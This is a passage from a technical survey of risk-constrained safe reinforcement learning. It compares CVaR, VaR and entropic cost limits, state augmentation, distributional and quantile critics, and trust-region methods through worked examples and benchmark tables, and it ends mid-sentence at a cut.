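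A per-step limit gives a loose guarantee for the whole episode. An episode's total cost exceeds 100t by no more than the sum of the amounts by which its steps exceed t. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the whole-episode CVaR is therefore at most 100 times the per-step CVaR. Here that bound is 20, which the clustered policy reaches. Lee and colleagues' formal constraint includes the corresponding factor for discounted costs, 1/(1 − γ), so a limit of d in that form also keeps the CVaR of the discounted episode cost within d. However, a limit of 5 also rejects the steady policy, even though its episode cost never exceeds 1.

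The weighting by time also means that, as α shrinks, the per-step measure approaches the worst cost of any single step, however late it comes. Lee and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a disaster in the distant future barely affects a discounted total.

### Why a whole-episode limit needs memory

An agent must track the cost it has accumulated to satisfy a whole-episode limit efficiently. Suppose a trip has two legs. The first leg has a cost of 0 or 4 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. On the second leg, the agent can take a fast route with a cost of 5 and a reward of 1, or a slow route with zero cost and zero reward. The limit is d = 5, with α = 0.05.

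An agent that remembers the cost of the first leg takes the fast route if that cost was 0 and the slow route if it was 4. Its episodes cost 5 or 4 in total, so it never exceeds the limit, and its average reward is 0.5.

An agent without memory sees only that it is at the start of the second leg, so it must take the fast route with the same probability q in both cases. Its cost is 9 with probability q/2 and 5 with probability q/2. For small q, episodes costing 4 make up the rest of the worst 5%, and the CVaR is 4 + 60q. This stays within 5 only if q is at most 1/60, or about 1.7%.

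| Limit of 5 on | Best reward with memory | Best reward without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| VaR, α = 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.017 |

Under the average limit, memory does not increase the reward. Each use of the fast route adds 5 to the cost no matter when it happens, so both agents can use it in 60% of episodes. The agent without memory then has a cost of 9 in 30% of episodes. With memory, that share could fall to 10% for the same reward, but the average limit gives the agent no reason to prefer this. Under the CVaR limit, an agent that forgets the first leg loses 97% of its reward. The missing information causes this loss, though a designer might attribute it to the caution of CVaR.

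### Adding the running cost to the state

State augmentation supplies that information by adding the cost accumulated so far to the policy's input. Chow and colleagues use an equivalent quantity, the remaining allowance x, which starts at the threshold η from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula and changes from x to (x − c)/γ after a step with cost c. If x is negative at the end of the episode, the agent receives a penalty of λ/α times its magnitude, discounted to the start. Because each step divides by γ, this penalty equals λ(C − η)⁺/α exactly. It depends only on the final augmented state, so for fixed η and λ the problem is a standard Markov decision process, and ordinary algorithms apply.

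In the two-leg trip, with η = 5 and no discounting, the allowance is 5 after a low-cost first leg and 1 after a high-cost one. Taking the fast route reduces an allowance of 5 to 0, which brings no penalty. It reduces an allowance of 1 to −4, and the penalty is then 4λ/0.05 = 80λ. Any λ above 1/80 makes this penalty large enough that the fast route is worth taking only after a low-cost first leg, which is the optimal policy.

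Chow and colleagues train the policy, η and λ together at three speeds:

- η changes fastest. It rises when more than a share α of recent episodes cost at least η and falls when fewer do, so it settles near the VaR.
- The policy changes more slowly. Every episode affects it through reward, but only those costing at least η affect it through the safety penalty.
- λ changes slowest. It rises while η plus the average excess divided by α is above d.

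Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a locally optimal one, assuming a finite number of states, a bound on episode length, and a policy that satisfies the limit strictly. A locally optimal policy can still earn less than the best one, as in the maze, where the feasible set has a gap. They also give actor-critic versions because estimates from whole episodes are noisy. The critic predicts future cost from the augmented state, which allows an update at every step.

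Under a CVaR limit, some optimal policy depends only on the time, the current state and the discounted cost so far, but it may have to choose at random. For a fixed η, the CVaR limit is an average limit in the augmented problem, and Altman's theory of constrained Markov decision processes then provides an optimal policy that needs no further memory. In the guarded maze with a single starting point, p = 0.10 and α = 0.05, the best policy takes the short route in one episode out of 32, which requires a random choice. Chow and colleagues, citing Ott (2010) and Bäuerle and Ott (2011), therefore claim too much when they say that some optimal policy of this form is deterministic. *Saute RL* (2022) notes that the two cited works cover only the optimisation of CVaR, and that gaps may remain when CVaR is a constraint.

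Augmentation also makes the problem larger, because the agent has to learn what to do in each place at each level of past cost. Cheng (2026), in *Risk-Aware Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a table-based learner with a running cost to dispatch taxis under a CVaR limit. The learner met the test criteria with one and two taxis but stalled in every training run with three. Cheng attributes this partly to the size of the table and partly to the greater variance of the taxis' joint cost. The running cost is only one reason the table is large, since the table also grows with the taxis' joint positions and actions.

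### A decomposition that gives the wrong answer

In a separate 2015 paper, Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone proposed tracking a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of an unbounded running cost. This level is the inverse of the adversary's budget in Godbout and colleagues' method. When CVaR's imagined adversary replaces the probability p_s of a next state s with a weight ζ_s, the level from that state onwards becomes αζ_s/p_s. Many later algorithms use this method.

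Hau and colleagues prove that this decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy but can fail when an algorithm uses it to find the best policy. Their counterexample uses rewards, so CVaR at α = 0.5 is the mean of the lowest half of outcomes, and higher is better. The agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. In the left room, a risky action gives a reward of −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and a safe action gives 0. The right room always gives 10.

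If the agent chooses the risky action, 20% of all episodes have a return of −50 and another 30% with a return of 10 complete the worst half, so the CVaR is −14. The safe action has a CVaR of 0, and choosing at random does no better. The correct optimum is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

The error arises because the decomposition picks the best action separately for each set of weights, as if the agent could see the adversary's weights before acting. At a weight of 0.6 on the left room, both actions score 4, and at any other weight the better action scores at least 4. A real policy has to choose its action before the adversary chooses the weights. The worst weight on the left room is then 0.4 for the risky action, which scores −14, and 1 for the safe action, which scores 0.

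A finer grid of risk levels doesn't remove the error. The error is dangerous because the method can overstate the best achievable CVaR of reward, and so understate the risk. A designer who required a CVaR of at least 2 in this example would conclude that a suitable policy exists when none does. Hau and colleagues list several published methods whose optimality claims fail for this reason, and they note that the error also affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) confirms the refutation and traces the error to a gap between the value the algorithm assigns to a policy and the policy's true CVaR.

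VaR does not have this problem, and Hau and colleagues prove that a similar decomposition finds the best VaR. They also state that methods that track accumulated reward or cost, including the algorithms of Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, are unaffected.

### Penalising only the episodes that exceed the limit

A running total allows a simpler penalty than the usual multiplier. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) leave the reward unchanged while the total is within d. At the step where the total passes d, they subtract λ times the excess from the reward, and after that they subtract λ times each further cost. An episode's total penalty is therefore λ(C − d)⁺, which is zero if the episode stays within the limit.

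The ordinary multiplier penalises all cost equally. On the two-leg trip, it adds a penalty of 5λ for the fast route after either first leg, so the agent always takes that route when λ is below 0.2 and never does when λ is above 0.2. Jiang and colleagues' penalty is zero after a low-cost first leg and 4λ after a high-cost one, so any λ above 0.25 gives the optimal policy.

They prove that for every λ, the resulting policy is also optimal under a limit on the expected excess E[(C − d)⁺], for some allowance that shrinks to zero as λ grows. They call this a CVaR constraint, but it lacks CVaR's adjustable threshold and division by α. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a λ for every allowance. On the two-leg trip, a λ below 0.25 gives an average excess of 2 and a λ above 0.25 gives 0, so a designer who wants to allow an average excess of 1 can't do so by choosing λ alone.

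*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also gives a value of λ large enough to guarantee a VaR limit. This result uses a different penalty, λ times the whole cost of any episode that costs more than d. The sufficient value is the difference between the best reward without a limit and the best reward without any violations, divided by αd. For the two-leg trip this is (1 − 0.5)/(0.05 × 5) = 2, but any λ above 1/9 is enough, because the penalty on an episode costing 9 is then greater than the reward of 1. In practice, Jiang and colleagues start with a chosen λ and reduce it by 5% at a time while recent episodes stay within the limit.

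The paper's worked example favours the new penalty less than it seems to. Two routes each earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, a third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the average cost may be at most 4. When every route must have a probability of at least 0.1, the ordinary multiplier needs λ = 2.6 to produce a safe policy and the new penalty needs λ = 1.1, but both policies earn an average of 4. An agent that split its episodes evenly between a route with cost 5 and the route with cost 3 would also meet the average limit, and would earn 5.5. Penalising only violations encourages the agent to avoid them entirely, which suits a tail limit but leaves some of the allowed cost unused under an average limit.

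### Learning guarantees for an entropic limit

None of these results bounds how many violations occur while the agent is still learning. Ghosh and Moharrami (2025), in *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP*, give what they believe are the first such bounds for a risk-sensitive constraint. Their bounds use the entropic measure and apply to problems with finitely many states and actions and a fixed episode length H.

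The entropic measure alone doesn't require memory, because e^{β(past + future)} = e^{β·past} · e^{β·future}, so the past multiplies every option by the same factor. Memory matters again when reward is also considered. On the two-leg trip, the fast route raises e^{βC} by e^{5β} − 1 after a low-cost first leg and by e^{4β}(e^{5β} − 1) after a high-cost one, while its reward is 1 in both cases. Ghosh and Moharrami find that the best policy may depend on the past, and they add a remaining budget to the state, much as Chow and colleagues do.

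Over K episodes, the bounds on total lost reward and total constraint violation both grow in proportion to K^{3/4}. The bounds on the average per episode therefore shrink in proportion to K^{−1/4}, so halving them takes sixteen times as many episodes. Both bounds also contain the factor (e^{βH} − 1)/β, which at β = 1 is about 22,000 for episodes of 10 steps and 485 million for episodes of 20. The result shows that learning is possible in principle, but for long episodes the bounds are too large to reassure an operator.

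Because the usual duality result may fail for their formulation, they cap λ at a fixed maximum and base their proof on this cap. That obstacle may be avoidable, because an entropic limit is equivalent to a limit on the average of e^{βC}. If the state includes the running cost, this becomes an ordinary limit on the average of a cost incurred at the end of the episode.

### A policy that takes the limit as an input

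The methods above train for one limit at a time. Moghimi and Ávila Pires train a single policy, which they call a utility-constrained policy, for a whole range of limits. The running total starts at −b, where b is the cost budget for the episode, and each cost adds to it. A positive total means the agent has exceeded its budget. An agent that has spent 20 of a budget of 25 receives the same total, −5, as one that starts with a budget of 5. Each training episode draws b at random between 0 and 30, and after training the operator can choose any budget in that range.

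The constraint requires the expected excess over b to be zero, which strictly forbids every violation, so the program allows a small positive excess to make learning possible. A distributional critic uses the current state, running total and action to predict the distribution of future costs. It needs more than their average because the expected excess depends on how they spread around the remaining budget. The actor favours actions with high expected reward minus λ times the expected excess, where λ is a learned function of the budget.

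Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested five variants on a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a car drives to a goal past hazards. The table gives results at a budget of 25, from five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

| Limit on | Budget in training | Running total in state | Reward | Mean cost | Episodes above 25 | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess | random | yes | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
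| Expected excess | fixed | yes | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average cost | random | yes | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Average cost | fixed | yes | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average cost | fixed | no | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

With random budgets, replacing the average limit with the excess limit cut violations from 36.4% of episodes to 9.4% and made the remaining ones less severe, while reducing the reward by about 2%. With a fixed budget, violations almost disappeared, but the reward fell by 18%. Under the average limit, adding the running total barely changed the reward, as expected from the two-leg trip. These comparisons are stronger evidence for tail limits than Lee and colleagues' navigation results, because the variants differ mainly in the constraint.

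The full method is still far from satisfying its formal constraint. Its average excess is 0.094 × (31.4 − 25), or about 0.6, and its CVaR at α = 0.05 is between 31.4 and roughly 37. It would therefore fail both a VaR and a CVaR limit of 25 at that level. The variant trained for a fixed budget comfortably meets the VaR limit.

The benchmark requires only that the average cost be at most 25. By that standard, Moghimi and Ávila Pires report higher rewards than all their baselines in sixteen navigation tasks, and equal or higher rewards in six speed-limit tasks. On the driving task, the best earlier results that they know of within the limit were 29.08 for a method with a learned simulator and 22.09 for one without. The speed-limit comparison somewhat favors their method because they picked the best of four budgets for each task after training, though they found that the budget made little difference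 in most tasks.

The approach can also handle several costs at once. In a harder driving task with hazards and fragile vases, one version kept separate running totals for entering hazards, touching vases and moving them. With a budget of 15 for each, it earned a reward of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45. The version with a single total earned 12.5 at a cost of 17.2. An operator can also relax one budget and leave the others unchanged. Raising the hazard budget from 0 to 25 increased the hazard cost from 2.66 to 5.89 and left the vase costs about the same.

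Using a plain sum of past costs lacks a theoretical justification, but it performed much better than the discounted running total from the theory. Moghimi and Ávila Pires suggest that dividing by γ at every step inflates early costs and makes the range of totals harder to learn. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at the start counts as 2.7 after a hundred steps. The plain sum also matches the benchmark, which measures undiscounted cost. But the critic still discounts future costs, so the predicted excess counts past costs in full and future costs at a reduced value. Early in a long episode, this may understate the risk of exceeding the budget.

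## Learning to predict the distribution of costs

An agent with a limit on average cost can use a critic that predicts the mean future cost for each state and action. A CVaR limit also depends on how widely future costs vary. Running many episodes from each state would measure this variation. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, judged that this would take far too much computation, because training needs a new CVaR estimate for every state and action at every update. They instead trained a critic to predict the distribution, and used it to maximise the CVaR of reward in simulated driving. Lower values of α led to fewer collisions and longer waits for a gap in traffic. Yang and colleagues applied the same kind of critic to cost limits in the worst-case soft actor-critic.

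### The worst-case soft actor-critic

An ordinary cost critic learns from the rule that the mean future cost equals the present cost plus the discounted mean from the next state. The distributional Bellman equation extends this rule from means to whole distributions:

C(s, a) has the same distribution as c(s, a) + γC(s′, a′).

Here C(s, a) is the total cost from state s onwards after action a, s′ is the random next state, and a′ is the action the policy takes there. Yang and colleagues approximate this distribution with a normal (Gaussian) one, which is fully described by a mean Q and a variance V. Taking means on both sides gives the ordinary rule for Q. Taking variances gives a longer formula that simplifies to

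V(s, a) = γ² × [mean of V(s′, a′) + variance of Q(s′, a′)].

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after the next step, and the second is the uncertainty about what the next step will be. When the agent enters the guarded zone of the maze, nearly all the variance comes from the second term, because the next step determines whether the cost is 2 or 20.

Two neural networks learn Q and V from stored steps. Their losses come from the Wasserstein distance between the predicted normal distribution and the target. In one dimension, the square of this distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

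This loss can understate the spread if the program calculates each target from the single next state on record, as programs that learn from stored steps usually do. On the short route with p = 0.10, the mean is 3.8. Without a guard, the variance target is 2² − 3.8², which is negative, so the program replaces it with a value near zero. With a guard, the target is 20² − 3.8², or about 386, which gives a standard deviation of 19.6. The loss is smallest when the predicted standard deviation equals the average of the targets' standard deviations, about 2.0, whereas the true one is 5.4.

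Given Q and V, the CVaR of a normal distribution has a closed formula:

CVaR_α = Q + [φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α] × √V.

φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(α) is the point with a share α of that distribution below it. The factor in brackets is 0 at α = 1, 0.80 at α = 0.5, 1.75 at α = 0.1 and 2.06 at α = 0.05. Tang and colleagues print the factor as φ(α)/Φ(α), which is correct only if α stands for a threshold measured in standard deviations. With α as a share of outcomes, their version gives 0.77 at α = 0.05, and 0.29 at α = 1, where CVaR should equal the mean. Yang and colleagues use the correct form.

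The actor then learns from states in the replay buffer, a store of past steps. In each state it minimises the average over its own actions of

w log π(a | s) − R(s, a) + λ CVaR_α(s, a),

where π(a | s) is the probability of the action, R is the reward critic's prediction and w is an adjustable weight that encourages random actions. Apart from CVaR replacing the mean cost, this is the loss of SAC-Lagrangian.

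The program adjusts the multiplier λ in the same way. It averages CVaR_α(s, a) over stored states and the current policy's actions, then raises λ if the average is above d and lowers it if below.

### What the multiplier enforces

Yang and colleagues define a policy as safe if the CVaR of the remaining cost is at most d at every step. The multiplier λ doesn't enforce this, because it responds only to an average over states. A few states can have a CVaR far above d without causing λ to increase, if enough other states are below d.

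The multiplier doesn't enforce a whole-episode limit either. Suppose every episode has a total cost of 10, spread evenly over its steps, with no discounting. The remaining cost falls from 10 at the start to almost nothing at the end, so its average over the visited states is about 5. With a limit of d = 5, λ therefore barely changes, even though every episode's total cost is twice the limit. The replay buffer also contains states that earlier policies visited and the current one may never reach.

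In *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, Kim, Lee and Oh similarly criticize the worst-case soft actor-critic for constraining an expectation of risk measures instead of the risk of the total cost. When they tested a later version of the algorithm on four navigation tasks, its costs changed little between α = 1 and α = 0.25. A limit on the tail of the episode cost should have had a clearer effect.

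### The navigation experiment

Yang and colleagues tested their method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A simple robot had to reach a goal, and each step inside a hazard cost 1. They set d = 15 and trained each agent three times, for three million steps each. The table shows results for the version with fixed hazards, from 300 test episodes per agent (100 from each training run). CPO (constrained policy optimization) is a trust-region method with a limit on average cost.

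| Agent | Mean cost | Mean of worst half | Mean of worst tenth | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, no limit | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, average limit | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| CPO, average limit | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| Worst-case, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Worst-case, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Worst-case, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |
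| Random actions | 49.1 | 98.1 | 431.6 | −20.10 |

SAC-Lagrangian kept its mean cost within the limit, but its mean cost in the worst tenth of episodes was about two and a half times the unconstrained agent's. The agent trained at α = 0.1 averaged 14.3 in its worst tenth, just within its limit, and was the only agent below 15 on that measure. Its recorded paths stay well away from the hazards, while the unconstrained agent drives straight through them.

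The comparison between 141.8 and 14.3 probably exaggerates the effect of the tail limit. At α = 0.9, the Gaussian formula adds only 0.19 standard deviations to the mean, so the constraint is almost the same as an average limit. Yet the agent trained at this level had less than a third of SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost and earned twice its reward. Such a small change in the constraint is unlikely to explain that gap, but one bad training run out of three could. The fall from 31.4 at α = 0.9 to 14.3 at α = 0.1 is a better measure of the effect of lowering α, because only the risk level differs between those agents.

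At its own risk level, the α = 0.5 agent had a CVaR of 3.6, less than a quarter of its limit of 15. It also earned less than the α = 0.9 agent, so it seems to have given up reward unnecessarily. The Gaussian formula may be part of the reason, because it overestimates this agent's CVaR. Nearly all of the agent's cost came from the worst tenth of its episodes, which had a mean cost of 17.9. This implies a standard deviation of at least 5.4 across all episodes, so the formula gives a CVaR of at least 6.1 at α = 0.5. But this lower bound is still well below 15, so other flaws in training may have contributed.

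The cost constrained in training also differed from the cost reported in the test. The paper constrains the discounted cost, with γ = 0.99. When the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the 141.8 and 431.6 in the table must be undiscounted.

Yang and colleagues also trained the agents in a version where the goal and the hazards moved between episodes. All the constrained methods met the limit on average cost by the end of training, and agents with a lower α had fewer unsafe events during training. The researchers report no tail costs for that version, so the evidence on tail costs comes from one task.

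### The Gaussian assumption in the maze

The short route in the guarded maze has only two possible costs, 2 and 20, so a Gaussian approximates their distribution poorly. The table compares the CVaR given by the Gaussian formula with the true CVaR at α = 0.05, assuming the critic has learned the mean and variance perfectly.

| Guard probability | Mean | Standard deviation | Gaussian CVaR | True CVaR |
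|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 3.9 | 11.0 | 20 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 5.4 | 14.9 | 20 |
| 15% | 4.7 | 6.4 | 18.0 | 20 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 7.2 | 20.5 | 20 |

At p = 0.10, the formula understates the CVaR by about a quarter, giving 14.9 instead of 20. This doesn't matter with the maze's limit of 5, because both values are far above it. But with a limit of 15, the agent could take the short route every time, even though the worst 5% of its episodes would all cost 20.

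The error is largest when the costly event has probability α. The true CVaR is then 4.36 standard deviations above the mean, the maximum for any distribution by the Cantelli condition, but the Gaussian formula puts it only 2.06 standard deviations above.

The formula can also overstate the CVaR. On the short route, it does so when the probability of a guard is below about 1.2% or above about 19%, regardless of the guard's cost. At 20%, it gives a CVaR above the highest possible cost, so it ranks the short route as riskier than a policy that always incurs a cost of 20. Overstating the CVaR at low probabilities also reduces how often an agent may take the short route. With p = 0.10 and d = 5, the true CVaR limit allows it in 3.1% of episodes, but the Gaussian version allows it in only about 0.8%.

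### Quantile critics

A quantile critic avoids the bell curve by predicting the distribution's quantiles directly. The quantile at level τ is the cost that a share τ of outcomes does not exceed. To learn it, the critic makes a prediction θ, observes a cost z, and receives the loss

(z − θ) × τ if z is at or above θ, and (θ − z) × (1 − τ) if z is below.

At τ = 0.95, the loss for predicting one unit too low is nineteen times the loss for predicting one unit too high. Training the critic therefore raises θ until only 5% of outcomes lie above it.

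On the short route with p = 0.10, the average loss for a prediction θ between 2 and 20 is 0.1τ(20 − θ) + 0.9(1 − τ)(θ − 2). Its derivative with respect to θ is 0.9 − τ. If τ is above 0.9, the loss falls as θ rises, so the critic learns to predict 20. If τ is below 0.9, the loss rises with θ, so it learns to predict 2. Averaging the quantiles from 0.95 to 1 gives the correct CVaR at α = 0.05, which is 20.

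Each target is a stored cost plus the discounted quantiles predicted for the next state. Some critics predict a fixed set of quantiles. Others, called implicit quantile networks, take τ as an input and can predict any quantile, so one can sample many values of τ between 1 − α and 1 and average the predictions.

In *Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (2022), Yang, Simão and colleagues replaced their normal distribution with such a network. They report that accurately estimating the upper tail greatly improves risk-averse agents. Their journal article, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (2023), also reports excellent results for quantile critics in complex environments.

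Many programs round off the corner of the loss near zero to make training smoother, which slightly biases the quantiles. With the rounded loss used in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026), the estimated CVaR of the short route falls from 20 to about 19.8, which is still much closer to the true value than 14.9.

Keswani and colleagues also bound the effect of a critic's errors. If δ is the root-mean-square error of its quantiles, the error in the CVaR is at most δ/√α. At α = 0.05 this is about 4.5δ, so a critic that is accurate on the whole can still be badly wrong about the tail. A designer who knew δ could subtract this margin from the limit. Keswani and colleagues don't, because calculating δ requires the true distribution. They argue that the error is small because the critic's training loss falls quickly, but this argument is weak because the loss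 compares the critic with targets built partly from its own predictions. A quantile critic also can't learn about a guard who never appears in its data, which matters more as α shrinks.

### Trust regions instead of a multiplier

Better quantiles don't make the multiplier more stable. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2023), short for trust region conditional value at risk (CVaR), removes the multiplier. As in other trust-region methods, the new policy must stay within a small region around the old one. The program selects the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps an approximate upper bound on CVaR within the limit. If no change in the region does so, the program reduces CVaR regardless of reward.

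TRC still uses the Gaussian formula, but applies it to the cost of whole episodes. One critic predicts the mean cost and another predicts the mean squared cost. TRC averages both over starting states before calculating the variance, so the variance includes differences between easy and hard starts. These differences disappear when a program calculates a CVaR for each state and averages afterwards. Kim and Oh report that, in simulated navigation and a test with a wheeled robot, TRC achieved 1.93 times the performance of other safe methods and satisfied the constraints in every experiment.

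The follow-up, *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022), scores agents as the TRC paper does, by dividing the total reward by one plus the number of unsafe events. If the 1.93 figure refers to this score, an agent could achieve it by avoiding a few unsafe events without earning any more reward.

TRC learns only from episodes that the current policy has just produced, which is slow for complex robots. The follow-up also reuses stored steps, usually the latest 50,000. It weights each stored action according to how likely the new policy is to choose it, and it shrinks the trust region when the stored steps come from very different policies.

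Kim and Oh trained the agents at α = 0.125. Under the Gaussian assumption, a CVaR limit at this level is the same as a VaR limit at 0.05, because both place the limit 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. They recommend this level to designers who want to stay within the limit with 95% probability. Without the Gaussian assumption, a CVaR limit at α = 0.125 guarantees only that violations occur in at most 12.5% of episodes.

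In the robot test, agents trained in simulation drove a real Jackal robot past obstacles for ten episodes. Neither TRC nor its successor came within 0.2 metres of an obstacle, while CPO did so once. Ten episodes provide little evidence about rare failures, and the test left out the agents trained with the worst-case soft actor-critic because they had learned not to move. The successor had a clearer advantage in training, where it had the highest score and the fewest unsafe events in every task. However, its average-limit version had a similar number of unsafe events in two of the harder tasks and a better score in one of the others.

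SDAC, the safe distributional actor-critic of Kim and colleagues, combines a trust region with a quantile critic and makes two further changes:

- Ordinary critics learn from one step at a time and rely on their own prediction for everything after it, so early errors persist. SDAC mixes targets that include one, two, three or more observed steps. In tests, giving more weight to the longer stretches reduced violations but also reduced reward, because longer stretches vary more.
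- When a policy breaks several limits at once, a simple method repairs one at a time. SDAC looks for the smallest change that moves towards satisfying all of them, and limits the size of the step.

On four Safety Gym tasks with α = 0.25, the next-best method had 1.78 times as many violations during training as SDAC. On walking robots, SDAC met three limits at once, and its nearest rival needed 1.93 times as many steps to do the same. The walking agents used α = 1, so that result concerns limits on average cost.

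SDAC uses the predicted quantiles only to calculate a mean and a standard deviation for the Gaussian formula, and discards the other information they contain. On the maze's short route, the formula would again give 14.9, even with a perfect quantile critic. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is not coherent and may reduce uncertainty instead of risk. They chose it because Rockafellar and Uryasev's adjustable threshold had made training unstable in earlier experiments.

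### Searching over thresholds

In 2024 Kim, Lee, Oh and three colleagues published a method that keeps the threshold but no longer adjusts it together with the policy. McCarthy and colleagues describe the method as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the best policy for a fixed threshold, which is easier because the CVaR limit then becomes a limit on an ordinary average. The outer problem is to find the best threshold. A single policy network and its critics take the threshold as an input, so the program doesn't have to train a new agent for each value.

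In the earlier maze calculation with p = 0.10, d = 5 and α = 0.05, the outer search would choose a threshold of 4, which gives the best policy under the true CVaR limit.

The method also covers spectral risk measures. The program approximates the weights on different outcomes with a staircase, which needs one threshold per step. CVaR has a single step, so one threshold represents it exactly. The proof of convergence covers only small problems. With neural networks, the outer search depends on how well the agent has learned the inner problem at every threshold the search considers.

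### Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic

Keswani and colleagues also use a multiplier, λ, but measure risk differently when updating it. Their program records the total costs of recent episodes, averages the worst fraction α of them, and adjusts λ by the difference between that average and d. λ therefore rises when the average exceeds d, even if the critic underestimates the tail. The actor, however, still learns from the critic's CVaR in individual stored states.

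The other main change is to use three pairs of reward critics and add random noise to their updates. This technique, called Langevin dynamics, keeps the critics from all settling on the same poor solution. The same noise made the cost critic unstable, so Keswani and colleagues trained it with a standard optimiser. The extra critics add little computing time. A million steps on one walking task took 6.6 hours, compared with 5.6 for SAC-Lagrangian.

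The method was trained five times on each of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with α = 0.5 and a cost limit of 25. The table compares its mean reward with the best reward among those of five rival methods that kept their mean cost within this limit, and gives mean costs in brackets. One rival is a quantile version of the worst-case soft actor-critic, and the other four limit average cost.

| Task | Safe Langevin | Best rival within the limit | Rival's limit |
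|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,104 (3.6) | 2,846 (10.6) | tail |
| HalfCheetah | 2,828 (0) | 2,814 (0) | tail |
| Walker2d | 3,004 (5.1) | 2,873 (23.6) | average |
| Hopper | 1,293 (12.5) | 1,040 (15.4) | tail |
| Humanoid | 5,184 (0) | 5,428 (0.2) | average |
| Swimmer | 13.1 (2.4) | 21.2 (15.4) | average |
| Car Circle | 17.7 (8.9) | 28.4 (11.3) | average |
| Car Goal | 22.2 (10.1) | 23.9 (21.5) | average |
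| Point Circle | 46.7 (19.2) | 69.6 (4.0) | average |
| Point Goal | 11.0 (16.9) | 16.4 (17.4) | average |

The method kept its mean cost within the limit of 25 on all ten tasks and had the lowest cost on seven, including a tie on HalfCheetah. Among methods that stayed within the limit, it earned the most reward on only four tasks. The winners on the other six all limited average cost. This is partly because the benchmark checks only mean cost, and an agent trained to limit the tail of its cost distribution often keeps its mean below the limit. That doesn't explain Point Circle, where the winner had a higher reward and a much lower cost. The new method earned more than the quantile version of the worst-case soft actor-critic, the only rival with a tail limit, on nine tasks.

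The table reports mean costs, which don't show whether the method controlled the tail. The reported spreads suggest that it sometimes didn't. On Hopper, the mean is 12.5 and the spread is 23.4. Costs can't be negative, so some of the values averaged must have been at least 47, nearly twice the limit, whether they were single episodes or averages of training runs.

Keswani and colleagues also tested the methods in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with random roads and traffic. The limit was 0.1 unsafe events per episode, counting collisions and driving off the road. The new method had a lower average cost than the other methods, but none met the limit. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic. If they are right, no policy could satisfy the constraint, even one trained with a better critic.

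## Estimating and testing violations rarer than the data

Every method described so far estimates the tail from episodes that the agent has run, few of which lie in the tail. At α = 0.05, a batch of 100 episodes has only five tail episodes. An event with probability 0.001 per episode has a 37% chance of not occurring in 1,000 episodes. This scarcity makes it hard to determine how to change the policy during training and whether the finished policy is safe.

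### What a small batch does to the constraint

To enforce a VaR limit through the indicator I, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, a program has to estimate how the average of I changes with the policy's parameters. For each episode, the program finds the change in parameters that would make the agent's actions in that episode more likely, multiplies it by I, and averages the results over the batch. Episodes without a violation contribute nothing. If the violation probability is 0.001, about 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no violation and give a gradient estimate of zero. A batch with one violation gives an estimated probability of 1%, ten times the true value. The update then makes every action in that episode less likely, including the harmless ones.

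Tangri and Calliess measure this noise by the relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. For a violation probability p estimated from N episodes, the relative variance is (1 − p)/(pN). Estimating p = 0.001 with a standard error of 10% of p therefore takes about 100,000 episodes.

A sampled CVaR reflects the size of violations, but it still depends on the few worst episodes. Suppose a guard in the maze costs 200 and appears with probability 0.001. The short route's true CVaR at α = 0.05 is 5.96, just above the limit of 5. In about 90% of batches of 100 episodes, no guard appears and the estimate is 2. If a guard appears in one episode, the five worst episodes cost 200, 2, 2, 2 and 2, so the estimate is 41.6. The estimates are right on average, but none is close to 5.96. A Lagrange multiplier based on them falls after about nine batches in ten and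 jumps after the others. Keeping a longer record of episodes would reduce the noise, but the older episodes come from earlier policies.

### A condition on the mean and variance

Cantelli constrained policy optimisation, which Tangri and Calliess call Canary, avoids counting violations by enforcing the Cantelli condition on the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the episode cost C. The inequality behind the condition has a short proof. If C exceeds its mean by at least x, then for any u ≥ 0 the square (C − μ + u)² is at least (x + u)². Markov's inequality then gives

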